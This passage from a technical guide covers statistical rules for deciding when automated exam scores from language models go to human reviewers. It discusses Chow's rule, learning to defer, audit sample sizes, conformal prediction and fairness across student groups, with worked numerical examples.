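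4. **Reviewer minutes.** Someone has to time the reviews, including the time spent finding the right page. Sixteen assistants spent about 80 hours grading the chemistry exam by hand, or roughly 14 seconds per problem part. Flagged work is likely to be slower, because it contains the hard cases. If it takes twice as long as average, reviewing 37% of the work uses 74% of the original time. At three times as long, nothing is saved.

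## Combining several warning signs into one rule

Even a fair comparison would only rank the triggers, and a department may want to combine the evidence from all of them. To do that, staff have to estimate how much harm an automated score is likely to cause, how much of that harm a reviewer would prevent, and what the review would cost. Engineers worked out this calculation long before language models existed.

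### Chow's rule

In 1957, C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters and could leave doubtful ones undecided. His 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gives the rule with the best trade-off between errors and undecided cases.

To apply it to scoring, let one wrong score cost 1 unit and one review cost c units, and assume for now that reviewers never make mistakes. If an automated score is right with probability p, accepting it costs 1 − p on average, and reviewing it costs c. A review is therefore worthwhile when

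1 − p > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c

Suppose staff would spend up to 20 minutes to prevent one wrong score, and a review takes 2 minutes. Then c = 2/20 = 0.1, so they should review every score with less than 90% confidence. Each decision affects only one answer and the losses in minutes add up, so choosing the option with the smaller expected loss for each answer gives the smallest expected total of any rule based on the same probabilities.

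Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the share of rejected cases changes with the threshold. If the probabilities are right, averaging the chance of error across accepted scores gives their error rate without any human grading. But confidence numbers are often wrong, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule then no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which improved the classification of remote-sensing images. A scoring system might similarly need higher confidence to accept partial credit than to accept full marks.

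### Reviewers make mistakes too

Let c be the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of a wrong score, and let h be the probability that the reviewer is wrong. A review then costs c + h on average, so staff should review a score when its chance of error exceeds c + h. With c = 0.1 and h = 0.05, the threshold is 15%. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for a model that can't be retrained, which is to defer to an expert when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of asking them.

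The value of h should depend on the answer, because answers that are hard for the software are often hard for people too. Suppose the software misjudges 40% of answers on faint scans and reviewers misjudge 35%. Reviewing 100 of these answers prevents 5 errors but costs as much as 10 errors, so it is better to accept the scores or ask for new scans. A rule that ignored h would send these answers to review first. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) give the example of a skin cancer that a model detects poorly and a doctor detects even less reliably, so the model should make the decision despite its uncertainty.

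Reviewers can also replace a right score with a wrong one. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example whose numbers also fit grading. If 20% of automated scores are wrong, and reviewers leave 60% of those wrong and make 10% of the right ones wrong, the error rate after review is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20, the same as before review.

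The value of h also varies. *CHiLLER* (2026), which describes a grading system with a teacher in the loop, lists fatigue and the order of answers among the reasons people grade similar work differently. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies deferral to experts whose accuracy changes over time.

### Expected point error

With partial credit, the size of an error matters as well as its probability. The expected point error of an automated score s is

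Σ |s − g| × P(g)

where P(g) is the probability that g is the right score, and the sum runs over all possible scores. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, study the general form of this sum, in which any measure of loss can replace the point difference.

Suppose an answer received 3 points out of 4, and the right score is 4 with probability 0.35, 3 with probability 0.55 and 2 with probability 0.10. The expected error is 0.35 × 1 + 0.55 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.45 points. If a reviewer's score for such an answer is off by 0.15 points on average, a review reduces the expected error by 0.30 points.

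Whether that is worth a reviewer's time depends on how many minutes staff would spend to remove one point of error:

| One point of error is worth | Longest worthwhile review | 1-minute review | 2-minute review | 4-minute review |
|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.5 minutes | Review | Accept | Accept |
| 10 minutes | 3 minutes | Review | Review | Accept |
| 20 minutes | 6 minutes | Review | Review | Review |

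The department itself has to choose the value of a point. It may be low for a weekly quiz and much higher for a final exam.

Ranking answers by expected point error can give a different order from ranking them by confidence. Suppose another answer received 4 points with 80% confidence, with the remaining 20% on a score of 0, perhaps because the student may have copied the result without valid working. Its expected error is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points. A confidence threshold would send the 3-point answer to review first, since its confidence is only 55%, but the 4-point answer has the larger expected error.

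Changing the automated score can sometimes reduce the expected error without any review. If the probabilities of 3 and 4 were swapped, the expected error would be 0.65 points for a score of 3 and 0.55 for a score of 4. The software should award the 4 before anyone considers a review, though a department may not want to tell a student that the score rests on this calculation.

The formula can also count points wrongly withheld more heavily than points wrongly awarded. The triggers at UC Irvine mostly look for underscored work, so they already include this preference implicitly. One could also argue for the opposite weighting, because students rarely report scores that are too high.

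### Turning flags into evidence

Triggers produce flags instead of probabilities, but an audit can turn one into the other. Staff sort the answers in an audit sample by the flags they received and count the errors in each group. (A later section deals with what counts as an error when the human grade is itself uncertain.) The numbers below are invented, for a class of 1,000 answers and two of the triggers described earlier:

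| Flags on the answer | Answers | Error rate | Wrong scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 800 | 4% | 32 |
| Repeated runs disagree | 120 | 20% | 24 |
| Correct answer lost points | 60 | 45% | 27 |
| Both | 20 | 70% | 14 |

Because the error rates put both triggers on the same scale, staff can apply Chow's rule to each group. If c + h is 0.15, every group with a flag has an error rate above the threshold, so the best rule is to review any flagged answer. If c + h is 0.30, perhaps because reviews take longer, disagreement between runs no longer justifies a review on its own.

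The next table gives the total loss under five rules. Each wrong score accepted without review adds 1, and each review adds c + h.

| Rule | Reviewed | Errors accepted | Total cost at 0.15 | Total cost at 0.30 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Review nothing | 0 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Review if both flags | 20 | 83 | 86 | 89 |
| Review if a correct answer lost points | 80 | 56 | 68 | **80** |
| Review if any flag | 200 | 32 | **62** | 92 |
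| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 150 | 300 |

At the higher cost, reviewing every flagged answer is only slightly better than reviewing nothing. The disagreement trigger still finds errors at the same 20% rate, but that is now too low to justify the cost of the reviews. These rules minimise average cost but don't guarantee a particular level of error among accepted scores, which would require the methods in the next section.

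### Logistic regression for many signals

Two flags make four groups, but five make 32 and ten make 1,024. Most of those groups would contain too few audited answers to give a useful error rate. Signals such as the spread between runs also have many possible values. Logistic regression avoids the need for separate groups by giving each signal a weight and adding the weights up:

log(e / (1 − e)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

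Here e is the chance that the score is wrong, and x₁ is 1 if the first flag is present and 0 if not. If the flag is a measurement, such as a standard deviation, x₁ can be its value instead. Software finds the weights that make the audited results most likely.

In the invented class, unflagged answers have an error rate of 4%, so b₀ = log(0.04/0.96) = −3.18. Answers with only the disagreement flag have an error rate of 20%, which gives that flag a weight of 1.79. Answers flagged only as correct but marked down have an error rate of 45%, which gives a weight of 2.98. For an answer with both flags, b₀ and the two weights add up to 1.59, which corresponds to an error rate of 83%, but the audited rate was 70%. Adding the weights overstates the risk because the flags partly respond to the same errors, so the second adds less than it would alone. An extra term of −0.74 for answers with both flags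 corrects this.

In *Learning When to Defer to Humans for Short Answer Grading*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on middle-school students' written answers about roller coaster physics. A small language model rated each answer incorrect, partially correct or correct. Its ratings matched the human grades on only 62% of the test answers, compared with about 93% for individual human coders.

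The team trained a logistic regression on 447 graded answers to predict when the model was wrong. The regression's inputs were the model's three probabilities, a number for the predicted class, and the model's accuracy on that question. On 467 other answers, the team compared the regression with a rule that deferred whenever the largest probability was at most 0.68. The last two columns are calculated from the published results.

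| Rule | Answers deferred | Accuracy after review | Deferrals that corrected an error | Accepted-score error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability threshold | 27.1% | 76.3% | 54% | 32% |
| Regression, equal weights | 24.2% | 78.0% | 67% | 29% |
| Regression, missed errors weighted 3.3 times | 65.0% | 92.9% | 48% | 20% |

With equal weights, the regression gave about eight more correct grades than the threshold with about 14 fewer reviews. The difference is small for 467 answers, but the extra signals seemed to help. With the three probabilities alone, 53% of deferrals corrected an error. Adding the predicted class raised this share to 62%, and adding the accuracy on the question raised it to 67%. The team compared these sets of signals on the test answers, so the improvement may be smaller on new work.

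The weighting sets the threshold in Chow's rule. If a missed error counts 3.3 times as much as an unnecessary review, the regression defers when the chance of error exceeds roughly 1/(1 + 3.3), or 23%. At this setting, Li and colleagues report matching the accuracy of expert humans with about two-thirds of the human effort. But one in five accepted grades was wrong. Overall accuracy is high because two-thirds of the answers went to reviewers who were assumed to make no errors. If reviewers had matched the reference grades 93% of the time, overall accuracy would have been about 88%.

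Li and colleagues also had to grade 1,322 of their 4,703 answers by hand to build and test the system. They expected to grade 2,199 more, so the system would save them from grading 25% of the answers. A department that could reuse the rule the next year would save more, provided the questions and the scoring model stayed similar.

### When simple flags are good enough

A department with a few hundred audited answers may do just as well with a short list of flags as with a more elaborate rule. Suppose it has audited 50 answers on which the runs disagreed and found 10 errors. The error rate is 20%, give or take about 11 percentage points, so it could be on either side of a 15% threshold. A more elaborate rule can't remove this uncertainty. Wrongly accepting all 120 of these answers in the invented class would also raise the total cost only from 62 to 68, because the total is almost the same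 whether a group close to the threshold is reviewed or accepted.

Flags are also easier to explain. Staff can tell a student that a person checked the work because it lost points even though the final answer was correct, and a reviewer who sees that reason knows where to look. A weighted sum of ten signals doesn't give students or reviewers such a reason unless the software also lists which signals contributed most.

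Auditing is simpler too. If a new version of the scoring model makes repeated runs more consistent, staff can see the number of flags fall and measure the error rate in that group again. In a regression, the same change could make several weights wrong at once without any obvious sign. A regression makes more sense when a department has many signals and thousands of graded answers, or when it needs to adjust how many answers go to review.

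### Learning from the reviewers' errors

The regression above predicts only the software's errors. Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which also trains the rule on the human's errors. They show that the older method, which applies a fixed penalty to every deferral, is the special case in which the human has the same expected loss on every example. Because records of real decisions were hard to obtain, their experiments simulated three kinds of decision-maker, including one who was less accurate on some groups of people.

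Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a practical way to train such a system. They add "defer" as one more possible output next to the ordinary answers. In grading, the outputs would be the possible scores plus "defer", with probabilities that add up to 1. For each training example, the loss is

−log P(right score) − [reviewer was right] × log P(defer)

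The bracket is 1 if the reviewer gave the right score and 0 otherwise. Training therefore always raises the probability of the right score, and raises the probability of "defer" only on examples that the reviewer got right.

The earlier 3-point answer shows why this works. The right score was 4, 3 or 2 with probabilities 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. Suppose reviewers are right on 85% of such answers. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the loss is lowest when the output for each score is its probability divided by 1 plus the reviewer's accuracy, and the output for "defer" is the reviewer's accuracy divided by the same sum. The output for a score of 3 is then 0.55/1.85 = 0.30, and the output for "defer" is 0.85/1.85 = 0.46. "Defer" is the largest, so the answer goes to a person. The system defers whenever the reviewer is more likely to be right than the software's best guess. This version has no review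 cost, though their framework allows one.

Training everything together also lets the software specialise. If reviewers are reliable on proofs and careless with long arithmetic, a small model can concentrate on the arithmetic. A department that pays for access to a commercial language model usually can't train it this way.

#### Fixed graders and numerical scores

More recent work therefore leaves the grader unchanged and trains only the deferral rule. A simple way is to estimate how often the model and the reviewer each err on similar answers and compare the two. Soen and colleagues warn that simple rules based on the model's own scores can fail when experts are specialised or when new data differ from the training data. Their method compares the kinds of cases the model handles well with those the expert handles well. Staff can then change the share of deferred cases without retraining.

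Montreuil and colleagues allow several experts, each with a fee, and any loss with an upper limit, including point error. The system picks the option with the lowest sum of fee and expected loss. For the 3-point answer, suppose a stronger model costs the equivalent of 0.02 points and leaves an expected error of 0.30, while a person costs 0.20 and leaves 0.15. The totals are 0.45 for accepting the score, 0.32 for the stronger model and 0.35 for the person, so the stronger model should rescore the answer. Their method can also decide which extra information to buy for the expert, such as a second transcript of the page.

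For numerical predictions, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) sets the penalty for deferral at the expert's numerical error plus a base penalty. The partial-credit rule above uses the same calculation. Vasilyev and colleagues instead use one fixed penalty for each deferral, which ignores differences in the reviewer's accuracy.

Vasilyev and colleagues compare two ways to estimate the expected loss. The first is to estimate the probability of every possible answer and add up the losses, weighted by those probabilities. The second is to train a model on past errors to predict the loss directly. They used the first method to predict the losses of a weak image classifier, taking the probabilities from a stronger one, and the estimates were off by 0.28 on average. The best direct prediction was off by 1.09. Rescaling the strong classifier's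 probabilities, which can help when confidence is too high, raised the first method's error to 1.71. A department would have to test both methods on its own grades before choosing one.

On eight public datasets with numerical targets, they used the direct method and mostly matched or beat two earlier systems. However, some of the ties were very easy to achieve. On concrete-strength data, the average loss of their best methods equalled the review cost at all four costs tested, the same result as sending every case to a person.

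#### Evidence from real reviewers

None of these results on learning to defer comes from student grading. Li and colleagues did test a learned rule on students' answers, but they trained it only on the model's errors, and every deferred answer received the reference grade. Raikote and colleagues' system retrains on teachers' corrections but still uses a confidence threshold. They leave rules that optimise workload and accuracy together for future work.

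*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested learning to defer on radiologists' actual readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI assistance. The software alone was right on 92.0% of the diagnostic labels, and the unassisted radiologists on 91.9%. Ordinary learning to defer, which combined the two, also reached 92.0%, so it gained nothing over the software alone. When the system could also send a radiologist the case together with the software's suggestion, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases deferred.

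Simple models beat the formal learning-to-defer loss in this test. One of the best used only the condition being asked about as input, and adding the software's output or the image did not improve it. If the same held in grading, a department could get much of the benefit by deciding for each question whether software or people should score it. But the dataset is small, and the team had to pool different radiologists' readings into one artificial expert.

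### When reviewers run out of time

A department may have eight hours of reviewing time and no clear idea of how many minutes a point is worth. It can then rank the answers by expected gain per minute and work down the list until the time is used up. These four answers are invented, except that A is the 3-point answer from before:

| Answer | Expected gain in points | Minutes | Gain per minute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
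| A | 0.30 | 2 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.80 | 8 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.45 | 5 | 0.09 |

With only 8 minutes, a reviewer who started with the largest gain would check B and remove 0.80 points of error. Ranking by gain per minute puts C and A first. After those two, B no longer fits in the remaining time, but D does, and the three reviews remove 0.87 points in 7.5 minutes. Having too little time left for the next review on the list matters little when there are hundreds of short reviews.

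The ranking implies the same kind of trade-off as the earlier rule. If the last answer reviewed gains 0.10 points per minute, the department is in effect valuing one point at 10 minutes of reviewing time. Some departments may think a point is worth more than that, which would be a reason to add reviewing time.

A ranking is also easier to adjust than an unordered list of flags like the one from the 2026 ETH Zurich exam. *Learning to Defer with Scoring Functions* (2026) proposes ranking cases by the expected benefit of passing them to a person, so that users can change the share they pass on without training a new rule.

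Online homework answers arrive continuously, so reviews can pile up. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) extend Chow's rule to account for the resulting delays. A system should defer a case when the expected harm of accepting its automatic score exceeds the combined burden of reviewing it and delaying later cases, so the threshold for deferring rises as the backlog grows.

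Suppose a reviewer finishes one answer an hour and each hour of waiting adds a penalty of 0.01 units per answer. If no more work arrives, adding an answer to an empty queue adds a waiting penalty of 0.01, while adding one behind 19 others adds 0.20. A score with a 15% chance of error might be worth reviewing in a quiet week but not right after a deadline. Saketos and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on mathematics and medical questions. They assumed that experts are always right, which would overstate the value of reviews in grading.

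### Scores near a pass mark

One point of error usually matters more if it changes whether a student passes, so the same calculation can add a penalty for a wrong pass or fail result. Suppose the 3-point answer is from an exam with a pass mark of 26, the student's other scores are all correct, and the department considers a wrong result as harmful as 10 points of ordinary error.

| Automated total | Chance that the result is wrong | Expected harm in points |
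|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 35% | 0.45 + 3.50 = 3.95 |
| 26 | 10% | 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45 |
| 27 | 0% | 0.45 |

A student with a total of 25 should have passed if the right score for this answer is 4, and a student with 26 should have failed if it is 2. At 27, neither correction changes the result. In this example, a review removes two-thirds of the point error (0.30 out of 0.45). If it also removes two-thirds of the harm from wrong pass/fail results, and removing one point of error is worth 10 minutes of staff time, staff could justify spending about 26 minutes on the answer at a total of 25, nearly 10 minutes at 26, and 3 minutes at 27.

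When a score is just below the pass mark, the pass/fail result can be wrong only if the work was underscored, so a correct final answer that lost points is an especially useful warning sign. For scores just above the pass mark, staff should look for overscoring, for example by checking for full marks on a wrong final answer.

Examiners were checking scripts near grade boundaries before they had automated scoring. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* mentions these checks on marking as part of quality control for British school exams. But closeness to a boundary shows only how much harm an error would do, not how likely an error is. AlGhamdi's boundary rule, for example, selected most of the exams whether or not their scores were doubtful.

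New Zealand's national literacy test sends scripts to a human marker if their scores are near the expected pass mark or if the software has low confidence in them. The markers don't see the automated scores. Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, found high agreement between software and people on the scripts near the pass mark, and suggest reconsidering how many of them need human marking. An expected-harm rule would still send scripts near the pass mark to a human when the software's confidence is also low, but would accept the automated scores for some of those where an error is unlikely.

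## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

An examination office may want a guarantee that, for example, fewer than 5% of accepted scores are wrong, rather than the lowest total cost. Staff can check only a sample of the accepted scores, and a sample can by chance contain unusually few errors, which makes a bad threshold look good. The guarantee therefore needs both a limit on the error rate among accepted scores and a level of confidence that the limit holds. The examples below use a 5% limit and 95% confidence unless stated otherwise.

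### Counting errors at one threshold

Suppose staff decide, before they see any human grades, to accept every score with a confidence of at least 90%. They draw accepted scores at random, have people grade those answers, and count the errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors among 59 scores would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. So if 59 checked scores contain no errors, staff can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

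A single error raises the required sample to 93, because

0.95⁹³ + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² = 0.04998

Two errors raise it to 124 and three to 153. A limit of 1% would take 299 checks without an error.

A good threshold can easily fail the smallest test, which checks 59 accepted scores and allows no errors. If 2% of accepted scores are wrong, the threshold will pass that test only 30% of the time. It will pass a test that checks 153 scores and allows three errors 63% of the time. Staff have to choose the sample size beforehand, because checking more answers until the test passes gives a bad threshold extra chances to pass.

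These counts only work for scores that are either right or wrong. For average point error, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compares several bounds that accept any loss between 0 and 1, such as the point error divided by the maximum score. The simplest, Hoeffding's, adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the average error in a sample of n checked scores, where δ is the permitted chance of a false guarantee. With δ = 0.05, this bound takes 738 checks to reach 5%, even if none of them finds an error. The empirical Bernstein bound, which also uses the variance of the errors, takes 174. Guarantees on points can therefore require far more grading than guarantees on error counts.

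### Trying several thresholds

Staff rarely know a good threshold in advance, so they might try 20 on the same audit sample and keep the passing one that accepts the most scores. Suppose the true error rate is exactly 5% at all 20. Each test then has a 4.85% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass 63% of the time (1 − 0.9515²⁰). Tests on one sample share many answers, so the actual chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

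The easiest correction is to choose the threshold on one set of graded answers and test only that threshold on a fresh set. Staff can also divide the 5% among the 20 tests, which gives each test 0.25% and raises the required number of clean checks from 59 to 117.

Kotte tests thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5%. Here is an invented example with the exact counts:

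| Confidence required | Audited scores accepted | Wrong | Most errors allowed | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 98% | 70 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| 95% | 100 | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| 90% | 130 | 2 | 2 | Pass |
| 85% | 160 | 5 | 3 | Fail, stop |
| 80% | 230 | 5 | 5 | Not tested |

The department would use the 90% threshold. The 80% threshold would have passed on its own, but it doesn't count because testing stops at the first failure. This rule limits the risk of a false guarantee, which requires a bad threshold to pass. The first bad threshold in the order has at most a 5% chance of passing, and if it fails, no later threshold is tested. Staff must choose the order without looking at the grades, and the strictest threshold must accept enough audited scores to be able to pass.

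### Sets of plausible scores

Conformal prediction gives each answer a set of plausible scores instead of a single score. Staff choose how often the set should contain the reference grade, for example for 90% of answers. On a question scored from 0 to 4, the method works as follows:

1. Set aside graded answers that played no part in training the model. This is the calibration set, here 99 answers.
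2. For each one, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the human grade. A high result means that the model considered the human grade unlikely.
3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new answer, keep every score with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.
5. Accept the score if the set contains exactly one, and otherwise send the answer to a person.

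Three invented answers show the last two steps:

| P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | Plausible scores | Decision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 4 | Accept |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 2, 3 | Review |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 2, 3, 4 | Review |

If the new answer resembles the calibration answers, its result from step 2 is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when ranked with theirs, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the 90th. This holds however bad the model's probabilities are, but bad probabilities produce larger sets and more reviews.

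The technical literature calls this 90% "coverage", but coverage also means the share of scores accepted without review, so "set coverage" is a clearer name. With a set coverage of 90% over all answers, fewer than 90% of accepted scores may be right. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers get a single plausible score and are accepted, while 400 get several. The sets may omit the reference grade for 100 answers. If all 100 are among the accepted answers, 16.7% of accepted scores are wrong. Errors will often be more common among accepted scores, because a set with several scores is less likely to omit the reference grade.

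### Conformal prediction on essays

Karim, Wang and Yuan (2025), in *Beyond the Score*, tested the method on three collections of English essays. ASAP contains essays by secondary-school students, scored from 2 to 12. TOEFL11 contains essays from a test of English for non-native speakers, graded low, medium or high. Cambridge FCE contains essays from another English examination, whose 40-point scale they reduced to three bands. They trained small open models on 70% of each collection and split the rest equally between calibration and testing, which left test sets of 267, 1,815 and 373 essays. They aimed for 90% set coverage.

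| Essays | Model | Set coverage | Average set size | Most likely score correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ASAP, 11 scores | Qwen-2.5 3B | 91% | 3.51 | 50% |
| ASAP, 11 scores | Llama-2 7B | 91% | 2.74 | 54% |
| ASAP, 11 scores | Llama-3 8B | 91% | 2.81 | 54% |
| TOEFL11, 3 bands | Qwen-2.5 3B | 89% | 1.32 | 77% |
| TOEFL11, 3 bands | Llama-3 8B | 89% | 1.29 | 77% |
| Cambridge FCE, 3 bands | Qwen-2.5 3B | 95% | 2.30 | 65% |
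| Cambridge FCE, 3 bands | Llama-3 8B | 88% | 1.74 | 66% |

Set coverage was close to the target in most rows. Karim and colleagues write that it was within one percentage point of the target on every collection, but the Cambridge figures are 95% and 88%. With so few Cambridge essays, chance could explain much of the deviation.

The sets were often too large to save much work. Qwen's sets for the Cambridge essays averaged 2.30 of the three possible bands, so at most 35% of those essays could have had a single plausible band, assuming no set was empty. The TOEFL11 sets were more useful, averaging 1.29 bands, which means that between 71% and 86% of essays had a single band. Up to about 15% of those single bands could still be wrong, since the sets missed the reference grade for 11% of all essays. The study doesn't report the error rate for single-band sets, which a department would need.

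An essay with three plausible scores goes to a person just like one with four, so smaller sets don't necessarily mean fewer reviews. On ASAP, Llama-2's sets contained about 0.8 fewer scores than Qwen's, but this doesn't justify Karim and colleagues' inference that nearly 20% fewer essays would need review.

### Controlling the error among accepted scores

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from limiting how often a prediction set misses the true score to limiting other losses, such as point error. The standard version needs a loss that can't rise when the threshold becomes stricter. The share of all answers that are both accepted and wrong meets this condition, but the error rate among accepted scores doesn't, because a stricter threshold may remove mostly correct scores. If 40 of 1,000 answers are accepted and wrong, that is 4% of all answers regardless of how many the system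 accepts, but 20% of accepted scores if it accepts only 200.

Alves and Vermeersch name multiple testing, which the fixed-order method above uses, as the other way to get a guarantee. They used neither way for their own predictor. They chose its threshold using a validation sample, so its 95% accuracy on accepted answers is not guaranteed for new answers.

A recent method called SCOPE tries to limit accepted-score error directly. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, designed it for language models that judge which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. The model judges each pair in both orders, and software averages the two probabilities. An average near 50% means that the model was undecided or that its choice depended on the order. SCOPE then looks for the loosest threshold at which the calibration judgments satisfy

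(wrong accepted judgments + 1) / accepted judgments ≤ limit

With a 5% limit, SCOPE requires 20 accepted judgments with no errors, or 40 with one error. Exact counting requires 59 with no errors, or 93 with one. SCOPE needs fewer because its stated guarantee is weaker. Its limit applies to the error rate averaged over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn, with no stated confidence for the one a department has. A threshold with a true error rate of 10% would still produce 20 judgments without an error 12% of the time.

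The average guarantee can also fail. Suppose 12% of judgments are wrong regardless of the model's confidence, the limit is 10%, and there are ten calibration judgments. All ten are right 28% of the time, in which case SCOPE accepts everything. Otherwise it accepts nothing. The error rate among accepted judgments is therefore 12%, above the limit. The published proof doesn't account for this case because it treats the calibration judgments and the new one as interchangeable, although only the calibration judgments determined the threshold.

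The problem matters less when the calibration set is large and the measure of doubt is useful, as they were in the experiments. Badshah and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 judgments, tested on another 1,000, and repeated the split 1,000 times. With a 10% limit, the average error rate among accepted judgments was 9.7% to 9.9% for four models on three benchmarks. Setting the threshold without the added 1 gave error rates of up to 12.4%, but that comparison also used a different measure of doubt.

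On the MT-Bench benchmark, SCOPE accepted 24.6% of the smallest model's judgments and 54.3% of the largest model's. With a 5% limit, these figures fell to 1.8% and 7.2%. Badshah and colleagues leave scoring single answers for future work, so nobody yet knows how SCOPE would perform with a rubric.

### When no useful threshold exists

Staff can work out in advance whether a limit is realistic. If a share μ of all automated scores is wrong and the limit is α, people must review at least

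(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the answers. This minimum assumes that every reviewed score is wrong. In a class of 1,000 with 100 wrong scores and a 5% limit, it is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. Reviewing 53 wrong scores leaves 47 errors among 947 accepted scores, just under 5%.

Real systems need far more reviews than the minimum because they can't put all the wrong scores first. In the seven-model comparison by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, about 26% of verdicts were wrong on average, so at least 22% would need review. The best run had to send about 80%.

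Kotte tested how often a limit on the error rate could be guaranteed for language models that extracted information, classified questions or answered them. The experiments covered 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence signal and error limit. The limits ranged from 5% to 20%, and each guarantee had to hold with 90% confidence. The most successful method found an acceptable threshold for only 80 combinations (11%). Those thresholds were reliable, and only one of 409 guarantees was violated across five random splits of the data. Most of the other combinations failed because the models made too many errors. On one set of factual questions, the average error rate was 80%, and no method could guarantee even a 20% limit.

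Guarantees also failed when the data changed. In 16 trials, Kotte set the threshold on one dataset and used it on another. The error among accepted outputs exceeded the limit in 14 of them. Adjusting the threshold during use, with feedback only on accepted outputs, did no better. A monitor that received the correct result for every output, accepted or not, stayed within the limit in all 16. Grading staff would need to keep auditing accepted scores to notice such a change.

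### Guarding against the worst case

Yu and colleagues cite two proposals that could help decide when a person should step in. One, from *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025), is for decision-makers who care more about avoiding bad outcomes than about getting the best average result, which Chow's rule gives. For each possible action, they find the worst outcome across the set of plausible labels, then choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

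In grading, the actions would be to award one of the scores or to ask for a review. The table assumes whole-point scores and reviewers who make no mistakes:

| Plausible scores | Smallest worst-case error | If a review costs 0.5 points | If a review costs 1.5 points |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Award 3 | Award 3 |
| 3, 4 | 1 | Review | Award 3 or 4 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1 | Review | Award 3 |
| 0, 4 | 2 | Review | Review |

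Reviewing every set with more than one score would treat the last three rows alike. The worst-case rule also accounts for how far apart the scores are, which suits partial credit.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that this is the best rule for someone who knows only the sets and their set coverage, provided the sets miss less than half the time. They also prove that well-designed sets work as well as the full probabilities. Such sets allow more misses on some answers than on others. For example, if the plausible scores are 0 and 4 but 0 has a probability of only 3%, it makes sense to risk a miss by leaving out 0, because this reduces the worst-case error from 2 points to none. Their algorithm uses calibration data to distribute the risk. They tested it on medical diagnosis and recommendations.

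The actual outcome is guaranteed to be no worse than the predicted worst case for at least, say, 90% of answers. The 90% is again an average over all answers. If a review has a fixed cost, its outcome is known beforehand and can never be worse than predicted. The outcomes that are worse than predicted may therefore all come from accepted scores, as in the class where 16.7% of accepted scores were wrong.

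*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness by calibrating a separate threshold for each action, so that the guarantee holds for each action on its own. In grading, answers awarded 2 points and answers awarded 4 could each have their own guarantee. The drawback is more caution, since doubtful cases may have to default to a safe action, which in grading would usually be human review.

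### Errors concentrated in one group

An acceptable average can also hide a high error rate in a small group, such as students whose handwriting the software reads badly. These numbers are invented:

| Students | Accepted scores | Wrong | Accepted-score error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small group | 100 | 15 | 15.0% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 35 | 3.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |

A random audit of 200 accepted scores would include only about 20 from the small group. To support a 5% limit on that group's error rate, staff would need to check at least 59 of its accepted scores and find no errors. To be 95% confident that the limit holds for ten groups at once, they would need 104 error-free checks in each group.

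A stricter threshold can raise a group's error rate. Suppose software scores 100 answers from a group and gets 15 wrong. If the threshold defers 40 right scores and 5 wrong ones to human review, 10 of the remaining 55 are wrong, and the error rate rises from 15% to about 18%. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) documents this kind of failure, in which average accuracy improves while the gaps between groups grow. It also reports that deferral can work well if the model is equally accurate for all groups before any deferral. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that models tend to be more uncertain about groups with little training data.

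The other proposal that Yu and colleagues cite, on fairness in deferral, is *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, 2025), which sets two requirements. Decisions that are accepted but wrong must make up at most a small share ε of all cases. In each group, the system must also defer at most slightly more cases than the best rule for that group from a chosen class of rules that make no errors on the cases they decide.

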